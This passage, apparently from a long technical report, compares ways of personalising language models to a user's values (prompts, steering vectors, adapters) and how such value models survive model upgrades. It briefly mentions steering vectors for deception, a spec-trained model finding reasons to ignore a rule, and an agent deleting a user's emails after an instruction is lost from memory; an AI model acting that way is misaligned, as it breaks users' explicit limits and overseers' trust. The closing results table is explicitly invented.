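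The test should score the probabilities as well as the final predictions. If a model gives the woman an 80% chance of taking the job and she takes it, its log loss is 0.32 bits. A model that gave her a 60% chance has a loss of 0.74 bits. Both predictions were correct, but the first model made better use of the information about her, provided that it doesn't assign equally high probabilities to its wrong predictions.

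Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose a written profile predicts 70% of the decisions correctly, demographics predict 65%, and only one of the two is right in a fifth of the cases. The researchers would then need about 620 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Easy decisions would add little because every method would get them right. It would therefore help to select people who say beforehand that they are torn.

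The predictions would also have to stay sealed until the decision is final. If the woman learned that her twin had predicted she would go, the prediction could become one of her reasons for going.

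## Whether a value profile works best in the prompt, the activations or the weights

A developer can apply a value profile through the prompt, the activations or the weights. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested all three on the same profiles and questions, so their study is the best available guide to choosing between them.

### How each channel works

Putting a value profile in the prompt requires no access to the model's activations or weights. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote two versions of such a prompt. The long one sorts all 19 of the user's values into five bands, from the strongest priorities to the weakest. The short one includes only the values that their selection rule picks for the question. If the woman scores 0.9 on self-direction, 0.3 on achievement and −0.4 on caring, and the relevance labels for her question are 0.5, 1 and 1, multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.45, 0.30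 and −0.40. The system then instructs the model to base its advice on self-direction and achievement, and to put both ahead of caring.

The other two channels start from pairs of replies to the same scenario, one that expresses a value and one that doesn't. To make a steering vector, researchers run the model on many such pairs and record its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the main experiment, each of the 32 layers passes on a list of 4,096 numbers for every word fragment. The most common recipe, which *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) sets out formally, takes the difference between two averages:

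*v* = average activation with the value − average activation without it

Subtracting removes most of what the two sets of replies have in common. With only three numbers per activation, replies that express achievement might average (3, 1, 2) and the others (1, 1, 3), so the vector is (2, 0, −1). Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a statistical variant that finds the main direction in which the pairs differ. While the model writes its reply, they add the vectors for the two selected values to the activations *h* at several layers:

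*h* ← *h* + α(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

The number α sets the strength. If only the achievement vector is in use and α is 0.5, an activation of (2, 4, 4) becomes (3, 4, 3.5).

An adapter changes the weights instead. The common kind, LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, usually multiplied by a constant:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

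If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use rank 16, so *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. Training adjusts only the weights in *B* and *A*, which total 131,072, less than 1% of the number in *W*.

They train one adapter for each value by direct preference optimisation. For a scenario *x*, a reply *y*⁺ that expresses the value and a reply *y*⁻ that doesn't, the loss is:

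loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

π is the model with the adapter and π₀ is the model without it. The function σ turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and β sets how strongly changes in the replies' probabilities affect the loss. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the achievement reply 7.4 times as likely as before and the other reply 0.37 times as likely. The logarithms of those numbers are about 2 and −1, so the bracketed term is 3. If β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.55.

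Each vector and adapter in this system corresponds to a value rather than a person. The woman's scores only determine which of them the system switches on, so she can read and correct her profile whether the developer uses the prompt, the activations or the weights. But anything about her outside the 19 values could go only in the prompt, because the system has no vectors or adapters for it.

### The three channels compared

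To get a varied set of users, Poole and Jahanbakhsh drew on the questionnaire answers of 959 Americans. For each of the 19 values, they chose eight real profiles in which that value was the highest, 152 in all. They also had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and a reasonable person could take either side. They used most of the scenarios to make pairs for the vectors and adapters, about 137 for each value. The final test ran every profile on 132 other scenarios, which gave 20,064 replies for each way of personalising the model.

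GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, on a scale from 1 to 6. The main measure is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own scores, counting only the values relevant to the scenario. It is 1 if the reply ranks these values in the same order as the user, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. A language model also rated how well the reasoning in each reply supported its recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

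| What the developer applied | Rank correlation with the profile | Judged logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering vectors alone | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus steering vectors | 0.478 | 3.16 |
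| Selected values in the prompt, plus adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Used alone, the prompt and the adapters did about equally well, and steering did slightly worse. The large gains came from combining the prompt with adapters or steering. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the methods provide complementary signals. The combinations may also have worked better simply because they influenced Llama more strongly, in which case a more forceful prompt would have had a similar effect.

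Results for a second model, Qwen3-8B, give some support to this simpler explanation. With the selected values in the prompt alone, it scored 0.541. Adding steering vectors raised this only to 0.543, and adding adapters raised it to 0.593. Qwen may follow written instructions more closely, which would leave less room for the other methods to improve the score. The researchers didn't tune steering as carefully for Qwen, though, so the comparison may understate its effect. They also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where they could use only prompts. The selected values again did better than the full profile, scoring 0.354 compared with 0.214.

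The short prompt's advantage seems to depend on naming the values that should take lower priority. In a separate run with half as many replies, removing those values from the prompt lowered the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, almost exactly the full profile's score in the main test. If a model already responds as though everyone cares about achievement and family, telling it that the woman cares about achievement may not change much unless the prompt also specifies which of the two she puts first.

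### How much of the gain a reader would notice

These correlations all depend on a language model's ratings. To check those ratings, Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate replies on the same six-point scale, some from the unmodified model and some written with the selected values in the prompt. Ratings for the selected values averaged 4.44 for the unmodified model and 4.62 with the values in the prompt, a difference of 0.19 before rounding. Ratings for other values did not change. People therefore noticed only a very small shift towards the selected values, perhaps partly because the unmodified replies already expressed them fairly strongly.

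The researchers left steering and adapters out of this study because they didn't want people to react to changes in style. We therefore don't know whether readers would notice the further gains from those channels. This especially needs checking for adapters, because OpenAI models labelled the values in the scenarios, wrote the replies used to train the adapters, and rated the results. The adapters may have learned to express achievement in the way that OpenAI models recognise most easily, which would raise their scores more with this rater than with human readers.

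It is also uncertain how much less logical the replies become. With adapters and the prompt combined, the language model's rating for logic fell from 4.00 to 3.41, but when 52 people rated a sample of the replies, theirs fell only from 4.10 to 3.88. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the language model gives lower ratings partly because the advice is self-interested. Even when they changed only the prompt, it rated replies that favoured personal values such as achievement lower (3.68) than those that favoured social ones (3.86). However, people hardly agreed with one another about logic (the weighted kappa was 0.10), so their ratings are not a reliable standard either.

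Steering had the lowest logic scores, and the people in the study did not rate it. In the same paper's residency example, the reply that combined steering with the prompt warned that staying with the residency might mean missing the chance to create something impactful, but then recommended the residency. A user who read only the recommendation would think the system had worked.

### Users who differ from the model's defaults

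The results also depend on what the user values most. The table shows the rank correlation for people with different top values.

| Person's top value | Nothing applied | Full profile in the prompt | Selected values in the prompt | Selected values plus adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over people | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Caring | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
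| Protecting nature | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Self-enhancement values, which include power and achievement, were the hardest to express through any channel. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think this is because the model tends towards cautious advice that puts other people first. This tendency explains part of the gap for people who value power, whose score started much lower than that of people who put nature first. Selected values and adapters together improved the score by 0.45 for people who value power and by 0.37 for people who put nature first.

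Achievement, by contrast, started fairly low and also gained less, at 0.32. If the woman puts her career first, the assistant will probably reflect her priorities less accurately than those of a brother who puts family first. Putting the full profile in the prompt did very little for people who value power over others, but they gained more than people in the other three rows from moving to selected values and then from adding adapters.

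### What a steering vector can carry

A vector can represent some things about a person much better than others. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as a tendency to flatter. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) applied the same method to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They calculated the steering vector by subtracting the average activations for the second set of prompts from the average for the first. GPT-4.1 then scored from 0 to 100 how clearly the steered replies showed the behaviour.

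| Behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked as well as prompting for general tendencies but much worse for characters that require knowledge. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change how a model tends to respond but can't supply facts. A value such as achievement is closer to a tendency than to a set of facts, so a vector could plausibly represent it. The woman's fifteen years of work towards this post are facts, so they have to be given to the model in words.

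The same experiments show that steering can easily make a reply less coherent. As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, the trait first became clearer and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompts. These figures are rough, because Bas and Novak steered only one layer of a small model and are inconsistent about which Llama model they prompted for comparison.

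*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* suggests a reason for such failures. It argues that adding a vector almost always produces activations that no prompt could. Steering is therefore not equivalent to prompting, and the model's later layers may handle these unfamiliar activations badly.

Better steering methods may avoid much of the damage. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate the effect of a prompt, and lets the strength vary from one activation to the next instead of fixing α. The version that acts on every layer expressed persona traits better than prompting did in all three models tested, but the simplest versions couldn't reproduce every kind of written instruction. Since Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a fixed strength at a few layers, their results probably underestimate what steering can do.

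### Where values sit in the layers

Knowing where a model represents values helps in deciding where to add a vector. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) examined how three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters represent 14 personas, such as a utilitarian or a political conservative. It recorded the activations at each of the 32 layers as the models read statements that did or didn't fit each persona. The personas became clearly distinct only in the final third of the layers, and in Llama 3 they were most distinct in the last one.

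Poole and Jahanbakhsh steered at layers 15 to 21, just before that final third. That may be a sensible place to steer, because the later layers can still work the change into a coherent reply. But Cintas and colleagues measured where differences between personas are visible, and an intervention may work best somewhere else. To find out where, researchers would have to repeat the steering experiment with the same vectors at different layers.

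Cintas and colleagues also found that representations of ethical views overlap. In the last layer of Llama 3, the five ethical outlooks shared 17.6% of the activation values. Political views overlapped less, and between 2.1% and 5.5% of the values were unique to each one. A vector meant to make an adviser more utilitarian could therefore easily change the adviser's other moral leanings.

Schwartz's theory predicts some of this spillover. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, built vectors for 20 values, Schwartz's 19 plus objectivity, and tested whether the vectors form the circle he describes. In theory, neighbouring values are 18° apart and the similarity between two values is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers correlated these predictions with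 the measured similarities between the vectors.

In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation reached 0.51 for vectors taken from differences in activations, compared with at most 0.12 for vectors optimised directly to make the model choose the desired answers. Both kinds promoted their target value about equally well, but only the vectors taken from activation differences also reliably promoted neighbouring values and suppressed opposite ones.

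For someone with a typical profile, this is convenient, because adding two vectors also shifts the related values in roughly the right direction. It is a problem for someone who puts two opposing values first. If the woman ranked both achievement and caring at the top, the system would add two vectors that partly point in opposite directions. If the two values were exact opposites on a perfect circle, their vectors would cancel out, apart from whatever all 20 vectors have in common. Poole and Jahanbakhsh recognise that values in tension could interfere like this in both vectors and adapters. With a prompt, one can at least state that both values matter to her.

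The circle is also less clear in models that have gone through post-training. Abootorabi and colleagues found that the correlation fell with every method they tried. With the best method, it fell from 0.51 in the base model to 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version, the kind most assistants use.

### A vector or an adapter for one person

A developer can also make a vector from a single person's answers, rather than combining vectors for general values. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) does this with personality questionnaires. The method finds the attention heads (components within each layer) whose activations best separate answers that fit the person from answers that don't. It then shifts only those heads' activations and searches for the strength that most closely reproduces the person's known answers. It stores about 1,000 numbers per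 person.

The test was to predict people's answers to further questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged over eight traits, Llama 3 8B missed the real answer by 1.11 points with steering, 1.39 with examples of the person's answers in the prompt, and 1.62 after direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o, a much larger model, missed by 0.85 with examples in its prompt. The paper claims that the method outperforms GPT-4o, but the two tied on the five main personality traits, and GPT-4o was clearly better on three darker ones such as narcissism. A stronger model with examples in its prompt can therefore predict a person's answers more accurately than a weaker model steered with a personal vector.

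Direct preference optimisation did badly here but well for Poole and Jahanbakhsh. One likely reason is that a single person's questionnaire gives it little to learn from. An adapter for one value can learn from more than a hundred carefully contrasted pairs, and the same adapter serves every user who holds that value.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether people prefer an assistant steered towards their own personality, using 300 ordinary requests and a larger Llama model. Evaluators preferred the steered replies 38% of the time and the original ones 31% of the time, with the rest tied. When the researchers reversed the evaluators' questionnaire answers, evaluators preferred the steered replies 29% of the time and the original ones 38%. Both effects were in the expected direction but small.

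A vector can also come from a few quick choices. In the pilot study for *Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 20 people chose one statement from each of about ten pairs, such as a preference for sarcasm or for sincerity, usually within three minutes. For several participants, the researchers made a vector from two or three texts the person liked and two or three they disliked. Between 70% and 85% of participants thought steering brought the style closer to what they had asked for. The models were small and old, and the pilot didn't compare the vectors with a sentence in the prompt that stated the same preference. The researchers judge simple text descriptions to be the most reliable way to give a language model a user's preferences.

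### Choosing a channel

Most developers should start with the prompt. A prompt alone did about as well as adapters in the main comparison, with less loss of logic, and it works with models whose activations and weights the developer can't access. The prompt should name the few values relevant to the question and those they should take priority over. Listing everything the user cares about makes the prompt longer and less effective.

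Whether a prompt is enough depends on the model, as the difference between Llama and Qwen shows. To test this, a developer could collect hard questions and generate replies with the user's profile, with no profile and with a reversed one. Readers who don't know which profile was used could then judge what priorities each reply expresses and whether its reasoning holds up. If reversing the profile hardly changes the replies, the prompt is too weak and adapters are probably worth training, especially if many users have priorities that the model tends not to follow when prompted.

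Steering suits a developer who wants to avoid training or to vary the steering strength between conversations. Current evidence supports it less for advice on hard decisions, where the user needs to follow the argument as well as the recommendation. A developer who uses it should check the reasoning at each strength, since a reply can express the right values and still contradict itself.

Facts about the user's life belong in the prompt whichever channel carries her values. A vector or adapter for achievement could make the assistant take her ambition more seriously, but the assistant would still need the prompt to know when her father's hospital appointments are. The same text can also go to a different model, while a vector or adapter is made for one particular model.

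## What survives a new model or a new training method

In 2026, Epoch AI counted how often a new language model took first place on its capability index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some new leaders were ahead by less than the uncertainty in the scores, so a stricter count would find fewer changes.

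Users don't have to switch whenever a different model takes the lead, but developers often switch models for them. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. The woman with the job offer may have ten years of decisions about her father ahead of her, so her value model has to outlast many of the models that use it.

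A simple measure of portability is how much of the benefit of knowing the person remains after the change:

share kept = (new model with her information − new model without it) / (old model with her information − new model without it)

Suppose the old assistant predicts 75% of her answers, and the new one predicts 55% without her profile and 70% with it. Subtracting 55 from both 70 and 75 gives 15 and 20, so the share kept is 15/20, or 75%. The subtraction matters because a more capable model may predict many of her answers without any information about her.

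### The same words in a different model

A written profile is the easiest value model to move, but the new model's response to it is harder to predict. For example, Qwen followed Poole and Jahanbakhsh's short prompts more closely than Llama did.

Chen and colleagues found even larger differences in a test of film tagging, in which small models read a film's description and predicted which of 15 tags a particular person had given it. Adding eight of the person's own tagged films to the prompt, chosen as the most similar to the film in question, raised accuracy by 0.5 points in Qwen3.5-2B, 3.1 points in Qwen3.5-4B and 7.6 points in Phi-4-mini. This closed 3%, 25% and 55% of the gap between these models and the ones they replaced, which had adapters trained for each person. Larger models may make better use of such examples, since in earlier work on the same benchmark they sometimes did better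 with a person's examples in the prompt than with training on them.

Part of the problem is that people write profiles with a particular model in mind. If the woman's old assistant was timid, she may have added "tell me plainly when I am being selfish". A blunter model could respond to the same instruction by scolding her. It is better to keep instructions that compensate for one model's habits in a separate file, so she can delete them when the model changes without changing the description of her values.

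### Reward models

A reward model can still be used with an assistant released years after the one it was built for, because it scores text regardless of which model wrote it. But developers trained it on choices between older replies, so its scores may be unreliable if the new assistant writes very differently. They could test this by checking its scores against a few fresh comparisons of the new assistant's replies.

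Replacing the language model inside the reward model causes more trouble, because a person's weights work only with the base functions they were fitted to. In the earlier example, the woman's weights were 0.7 for career and 0.3 for family, which gave a 62% chance of preferring "take the job". Suppose training with a new language model produces the same two base functions in the opposite order. The old weights then put 0.3 on career and 0.7 on family, so "take the job" scores 0.6, "stay" scores 2.1, and the predicted chance falls to 18%. In practice the new functions would probably be different mixtures of the old ones, which is harder to notice than a swap.

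The remedy is to keep her choices and fit new weights to them, which takes little data once the developer has trained the shared functions. If the choices are gone, the old reward model can score a set of replies and the new model can learn from those scores, though it will also learn the old model's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring how well a model of a person's values carries over to a new model. They predicted the one-to-five-star ratings that 100 people gave products. The old personalised model was right 73.8% of the time, and its replacement was right 64.0% of the time before it had learned anything about each person. Training the replacement on the old model's predictions for all 450 of a person's past reviews raised its accuracy to 74.5%. It reached 72.9% with predictions for only 128 of the reviews, and 75.1% with the person's real ratings for all 450. But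 the models could read the person's review of each product, so the task was closer to judging how someone turns an opinion into stars than to judging what they value.

### Why an old adapter stops working

A new model may lack the weight matrices that an adapter changes. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers of ordinary attention, the mechanism that relates each word to earlier ones. Its successor in the tagging tests, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24 layers, and 18 of them use another kind of attention that doesn't have the same matrices. The vocabulary of word fragments also grew from about 152,000 to 248,000.

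An adapter that fits the new model can still make its predictions worse. Suppose the woman's adapter adds 2 to the score for "take the job", because the old model started at −1 and the right score for her was 1. If the new model starts at 0.5, the same adapter raises the score to 2.5, which makes her seem far more determined to leave than she is. Chen and colleagues measured this effect with an update of Qwen3-4B that changed the weights but kept their arrangement. Copying the old adapters across lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and made predictions worse for 18 of 19 people. *ReLoRA* (2026) also tested copied adapters, on updated versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and reports that how much they lose depends on the kind of update.

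Several methods translate the adapter's weights. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, start from singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix *W* into directions and the strength of each:

*W* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

Their adapter may change only the strengths of the strongest directions. To move it, they project the change Δ*W* onto the directions of the new model:

Δ*W*_new = *U*_new *U*_newᵀ Δ*W* *V*_new *V*_newᵀ

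The method loses any part of the adapter that has no counterpart among the new model's directions, so it suits closely related models. The main tests involved moving visual styles between versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In one of them, the moved adapter scored 0.332 on an automatic measure of image quality, and an adapter trained directly on the new model scored 0.331. The method requires the original adapter to have been trained in a restricted form. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents ProLoRA, which removes that requirement, again for image models.

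*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models from different families. The method finds the linear transformation that best aligns the old model's main directions with the new model's, then projects the adapter. It needs no data and takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The paper reports an average gain over the unmodified models of 0.85% for moved adapters and 0.98% for adapters trained directly, but the 16 results it lists average 0.67% and 1.32%. These average gains are small, so there was little to lose in the move, and larger gains were often lost. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, direct training improved Llama's accuracy by 7.7%, while the moved adapter improved it by 0.2%.

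Another approach builds adapters on something that models already share. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter on attention patterns that are similar across models, then moves it to another model without further training. Those patterns encode syntax, so it is doubtful that they also encode a person's values, such as what she thinks she owes her father.

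The one direct test of translating personal adapters' weights to a new model went badly. Chen and colleagues implemented LoRASuite, a published method, from its equations and used it to move adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The new model tagged 8.9% of films correctly with the translated adapters and 26.3% with no adapter.

### Letting the old model teach the new one

Copying what the adapter does works better than copying its weights. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) keeps five examples of a task and has the new model write many more like them. A filter, trained while the original data were still available, discards those that look artificial. The old model with its adapter then answers the rest, and the new model's adapter is trained on those answers. On 27 reasoning tasks, Llama 2 7B with its adapters averaged 43.3%. Gemma 7B averaged 37.8% alone and 45.4% with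 adapters trained on Llama's answers. These adapters carried skills rather than anything about a person. A good new model may already have part of such a skill, but it cannot already contain the woman's priorities.

*Heirloom* applies the method to individuals, on a phone:

1. The old model, with the person's adapter, reads film descriptions and records a probability for each of the 15 tags.
2. The phone unloads the old model, since there may not be room in memory for both.
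3. The new model starts from a general film-tagging adapter and trains until its probabilities are close to the recorded ones.

Working with probabilities for whole tags avoids the mismatch in vocabulary and preserves uncertainty. If the old model gave "dark comedy" 55% and "violence" 45%, the new one learns that the person could have chosen either. Copying only the top tag lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

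The table gives the percentage of films tagged correctly, averaged over 19 people.

| Model | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model with general adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| New model trained on the person's own tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| New model taught by the old personal model, on the person's past films | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
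| New model taught by the old personal model, on public films | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| New model taught by the old general model, on the person's past films | 43.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 |

Teaching on past films kept between 98% and 112% of the benefit. The personal teacher was responsible for this, since accuracy stayed far below the old level with the same films and training but a teacher that knew nothing about the person (last row).

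The averages don't show how many answers changed. In the first upgrade, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, yet 14% of the tags that the old model had got right became wrong. Training on the person's own tags changed 21% of them. A new assistant could be slightly more accurate about the woman overall and still get wrong the one thing she relied on the old one to remember. Some changes are due to chance in training. When Chen and colleagues ran the same retraining twice, accuracy for a given person differed by two to three points on average.

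A model taught this way also keeps more of its teacher's mistakes. If the old assistant learned, wrongly, that the woman would never leave her father, the new one will probably learn the same. The study measured only single upgrades and counts a loss of up to two points as maintaining accuracy, so five upgrades in a row that each met this standard could together lower accuracy by ten points.

Old weights might still be useful as a starting point. *GRAFT* (2026) begins training on a new model from an adapter made for a different model, so that earlier learning helps with a new task. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, starting from the copied adapter gave worse results than starting from the general one.

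### Steering vectors

A steering vector fits only one model's activations, because another model's may have a different length and arrangement. To translate it, researchers run both models on the same texts and learn a map from the old activations *h* to the new ones *h*′:

*h*′ ≈ *Th* + *c*

The vector is a difference between two averages, so the constant *c* cancels and the translated vector is *Tv*. For example, if the new model has only two numbers per activation and the rows of *T* are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), the achievement vector (2, 0, −1) from the earlier example becomes (1, 1).

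Experiments in 2025 used learned maps to transfer vectors for general behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, between open models. How one person weighs her career against her father is a finer distinction, and a map that fits most text well could still fail to preserve it. The strength α also has to be chosen again, because a strength that had a mild effect on the old model may overwhelm the new one.

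Developers usually don't need the map. If they still have the pairs of replies used to compute the original vector, they can run the new model on them and compute a new vector directly. A map is mainly useful when someone has kept the vector but lost the pairs.

### The log as source of record

Text profiles, weights, adapters and vectors are all derived from something the person said, chose or wrote, so developers can rebuild any of them if that material survives. Training a new model on the original material can also work better than training it to copy the old model. Chen and colleagues measured how closely a new model's headlines overlapped with those written by ten people. In two upgrades, models trained on the people's own headlines scored 13.1 and 14.6 out of 100. Models trained on the old model's imitations scored 12.3 and 13.6, though they also had fewer articles to learn from.

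*Guardian Angels* bases its proposed twin on this principle. The owner's log is append-only, so the system can add entries but can't change existing ones. The log would also be used to train a better model later. It would include the model's own summaries and comments, and after an upgrade the new model would write new ones.

That last step only works if the log separates what the woman wrote from what a model wrote about her. Suppose an old model commented that she "feels guilty about ambition", and the comment is stored among her own words. Each new model could treat it as evidence and write a stronger version, until a guess made years ago looks like a fact. The log should record who wrote each entry, and the rebuilding should start from her entries alone. It also helps to record which advice she had seen before each decision, since an assistant may have influenced the choices its successor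 learns from.

The order of a person's statements also matters. If she wrote in 2024 that she wanted to run a department and in 2026 that she wanted fewer responsibilities, a model given both statements without dates may average them and treat her as mildly ambitious.

Rebuilding a whole twin takes a lot of compute. Branwen expects a person's archives, interactions and machine-written commentary to reach billions of tokens. Rewriting a profile of a few pages requires only reading the log once, with no training, so someone who wants a twin could move the profile to a new model first and the adapter later.

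### New ways of building AI

So far the new model has been much like the old one. Changes in how developers train and use models also raise the question of where the value model should connect.

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests. Advice has no answer key. In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen complains that chatbots put little effort into tasks without such rewards. But a prediction about a person can be checked against what she said or did, so her recorded answers could provide a reward. The scoring rule matters. If the model earns 1 point for a correct guess and nothing otherwise, it has no reason to report its doubts. If it earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to her actual answer, honesty pays. Suppose she would accept an offer like this one 70% of the time. The expected reward for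 predicting *p* is

0.7 log *p* + 0.3 log(1 − *p*)

which is highest at *p* = 0.7. A developer would need many people's answers for this, since one person supplies too few. The model could then learn the general skill of using a profile, and the woman would supply hers in the prompt.

Developers also train some models to reason over a written specification, a document of rules and principles, before they answer. A text profile of a person's values fits this design well because it can be added to the document after the developer's rules, and the reasoning may show which of the person's statements the model relied on. But the model may also find reasons to ignore a rule, as the character-trained model did in Khursheed and colleagues' experiments. A profile used this way should therefore be tested on tasks that would be easier if the model broke one of the person's rules.

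Assistants already keep notes from one conversation to the next, so long-term memory seems a natural place to store values. *Guardian Angels* describes current notes as mostly simple facts, such as where someone lives. It also describes a more worrying failure, in which some systems summarise the earlier part of a conversation that has outgrown the prompt, and the summary omits an instruction. An agent told not to delete a user's emails may then delete them. A limit that must always hold should therefore come from a fixed file that the system rereads at every step. Ordinary memory can hold softer evidence, such as the woman mentioning twice this month that she misses laboratory work.

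Agents that use tools offer another place to connect the value model, between planning an action and taking it. The value model can compare the plans an agent is considering, or a separate component can check the plan the agent has chosen. The check has to cover every tool the agent can use, because an agent barred from booking a flight directly could still book one through a travel service.

Of the possible changes in training, continual learning would make the most difference. If a model's weights change with use, there is no single day when a new model replaces the old one, and a value model can lose fidelity gradually. Running the same test questions on a schedule can reveal the loss. This is still mostly a problem for the future. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models learn from experience when they play a complex board game repeatedly. But a twin trained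 on each new entry in its owner's log would have the problem immediately.

### Value models outside the assistant

Another way to prepare for these changes is to keep the value model separate from any assistant. The Human Context Protocol, a 2025 proposal, would give people a store of preferences that they own and that different AI systems could read with their permission. The protocol would standardize how assistants request and receive this information. Each model would still interpret it in its own way, so assistants reading the same profile could give different advice.

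Exporting an assistant's memory is a simpler version of the same idea. The old assistant writes out its notes about the user, and the new one imports them. The notes are often conclusions without evidence, however. If one reads "prefers to live near family", the new assistant can't tell whether the woman said so last week or the old assistant inferred it from a photograph. An export would travel better if each entry carried its own history and a way to test it:

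| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | I won't accept work that clashes with my father's hospital appointments |
| Source | Her own words |
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Applies to | Contracts, meetings and travel |
| Exceptions | None without asking her |
| Test question | Would she accept a weekly Tuesday meeting if his appointments are on Tuesdays? |
| Her answer | No |

The last two fields are most worth adding because they let the new assistant's developer, or the woman herself, find out right away whether the new model interprets the statement as she meant it.

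*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) goes further and puts the values in a separate agent that checks the main agent's plans. The user chooses one or more "Creed Constitutions", sets of rules for a way of life such as veganism, and sets how strictly each applies on a scale from 1 to 5. Before the main agent acts, the separate agent checks the plan against the chosen rules and a set of basic ethical rules that applies to everyone. It can then block the plan, revise it or ask the user.

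The researchers considered training the rules into the model instead. The model could then plan and make the moral check in one pass, but training takes data and computation, and it doesn't cover the other software an agent depends on. A separate checker can work with many models and tools. Their prototype connects to outside models, including Anthropic's Claude, through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking language models to other software. However, a separate checker is another component to coordinate, and it must be capable enough to detect when a plan's real effects are disguised.

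Suppose the woman sets her rule about hospital appointments to 5 and a rule about free weekends to 3. The agent negotiating her contract plans to accept a Tuesday meeting and one working weekend a month in return for a higher salary. The checker should reject the meeting, but it is less clear what it should do about the weekend. A 3 means that the rule matters somewhat, but not how much money would outweigh it. One model might accept the trade, while another might ask her first.

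In tests on collections of harmful requests, the checker reduced harm scores by up to 98.3%, and with Claude Sonnet 4 the system refused every request in one collection. A checker that refused everything would do equally well on that collection, so these results are little evidence of whether the checker can tell plans a particular user would accept from plans she would reject. Testing that would require plans of both kinds, chosen by the user. The ready-made constitutions may not fit a particular user either, because a set of rules for devoted children describes a tradition, and the woman may follow only some of it.

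A checker helps during an upgrade because the developer can replace the agent and leave the checker alone. The woman's limits then stay the same while everyone learns how the new agent behaves. The checker also runs on a language model and will eventually need replacing, but replacing both at the same time would make any new failure much harder to trace.

### Moving one person's value model

Suppose the woman's assistant is about to change models. She has a written profile, a log of her own statements and choices, and 60 yes-or-no questions that she has answered and that played no part in writing the profile. She or the developer could proceed as follows:

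1. Copy the log and the profile. Run the 60 questions on the old assistant and save its predictions, since the developer may soon withdraw the old model.
2. Have the new model write a fresh profile from her own entries in the log. She reads it beside the old one and corrects it.
3. Run the 60 questions on the new model with no profile, with the old profile and with the rebuilt one.
4. Count the matches, and list every question on which the old and new assistants disagree.
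5. Ask her those questions again without showing her either prediction.

Here are some invented results:

| Version | Predictions that match her answers |
|---|---|
| Old model, old profile | 45 |
| New model, no profile | 33 |
| New model, old profile | 42 |
| New model, rebuilt profile | 46 |

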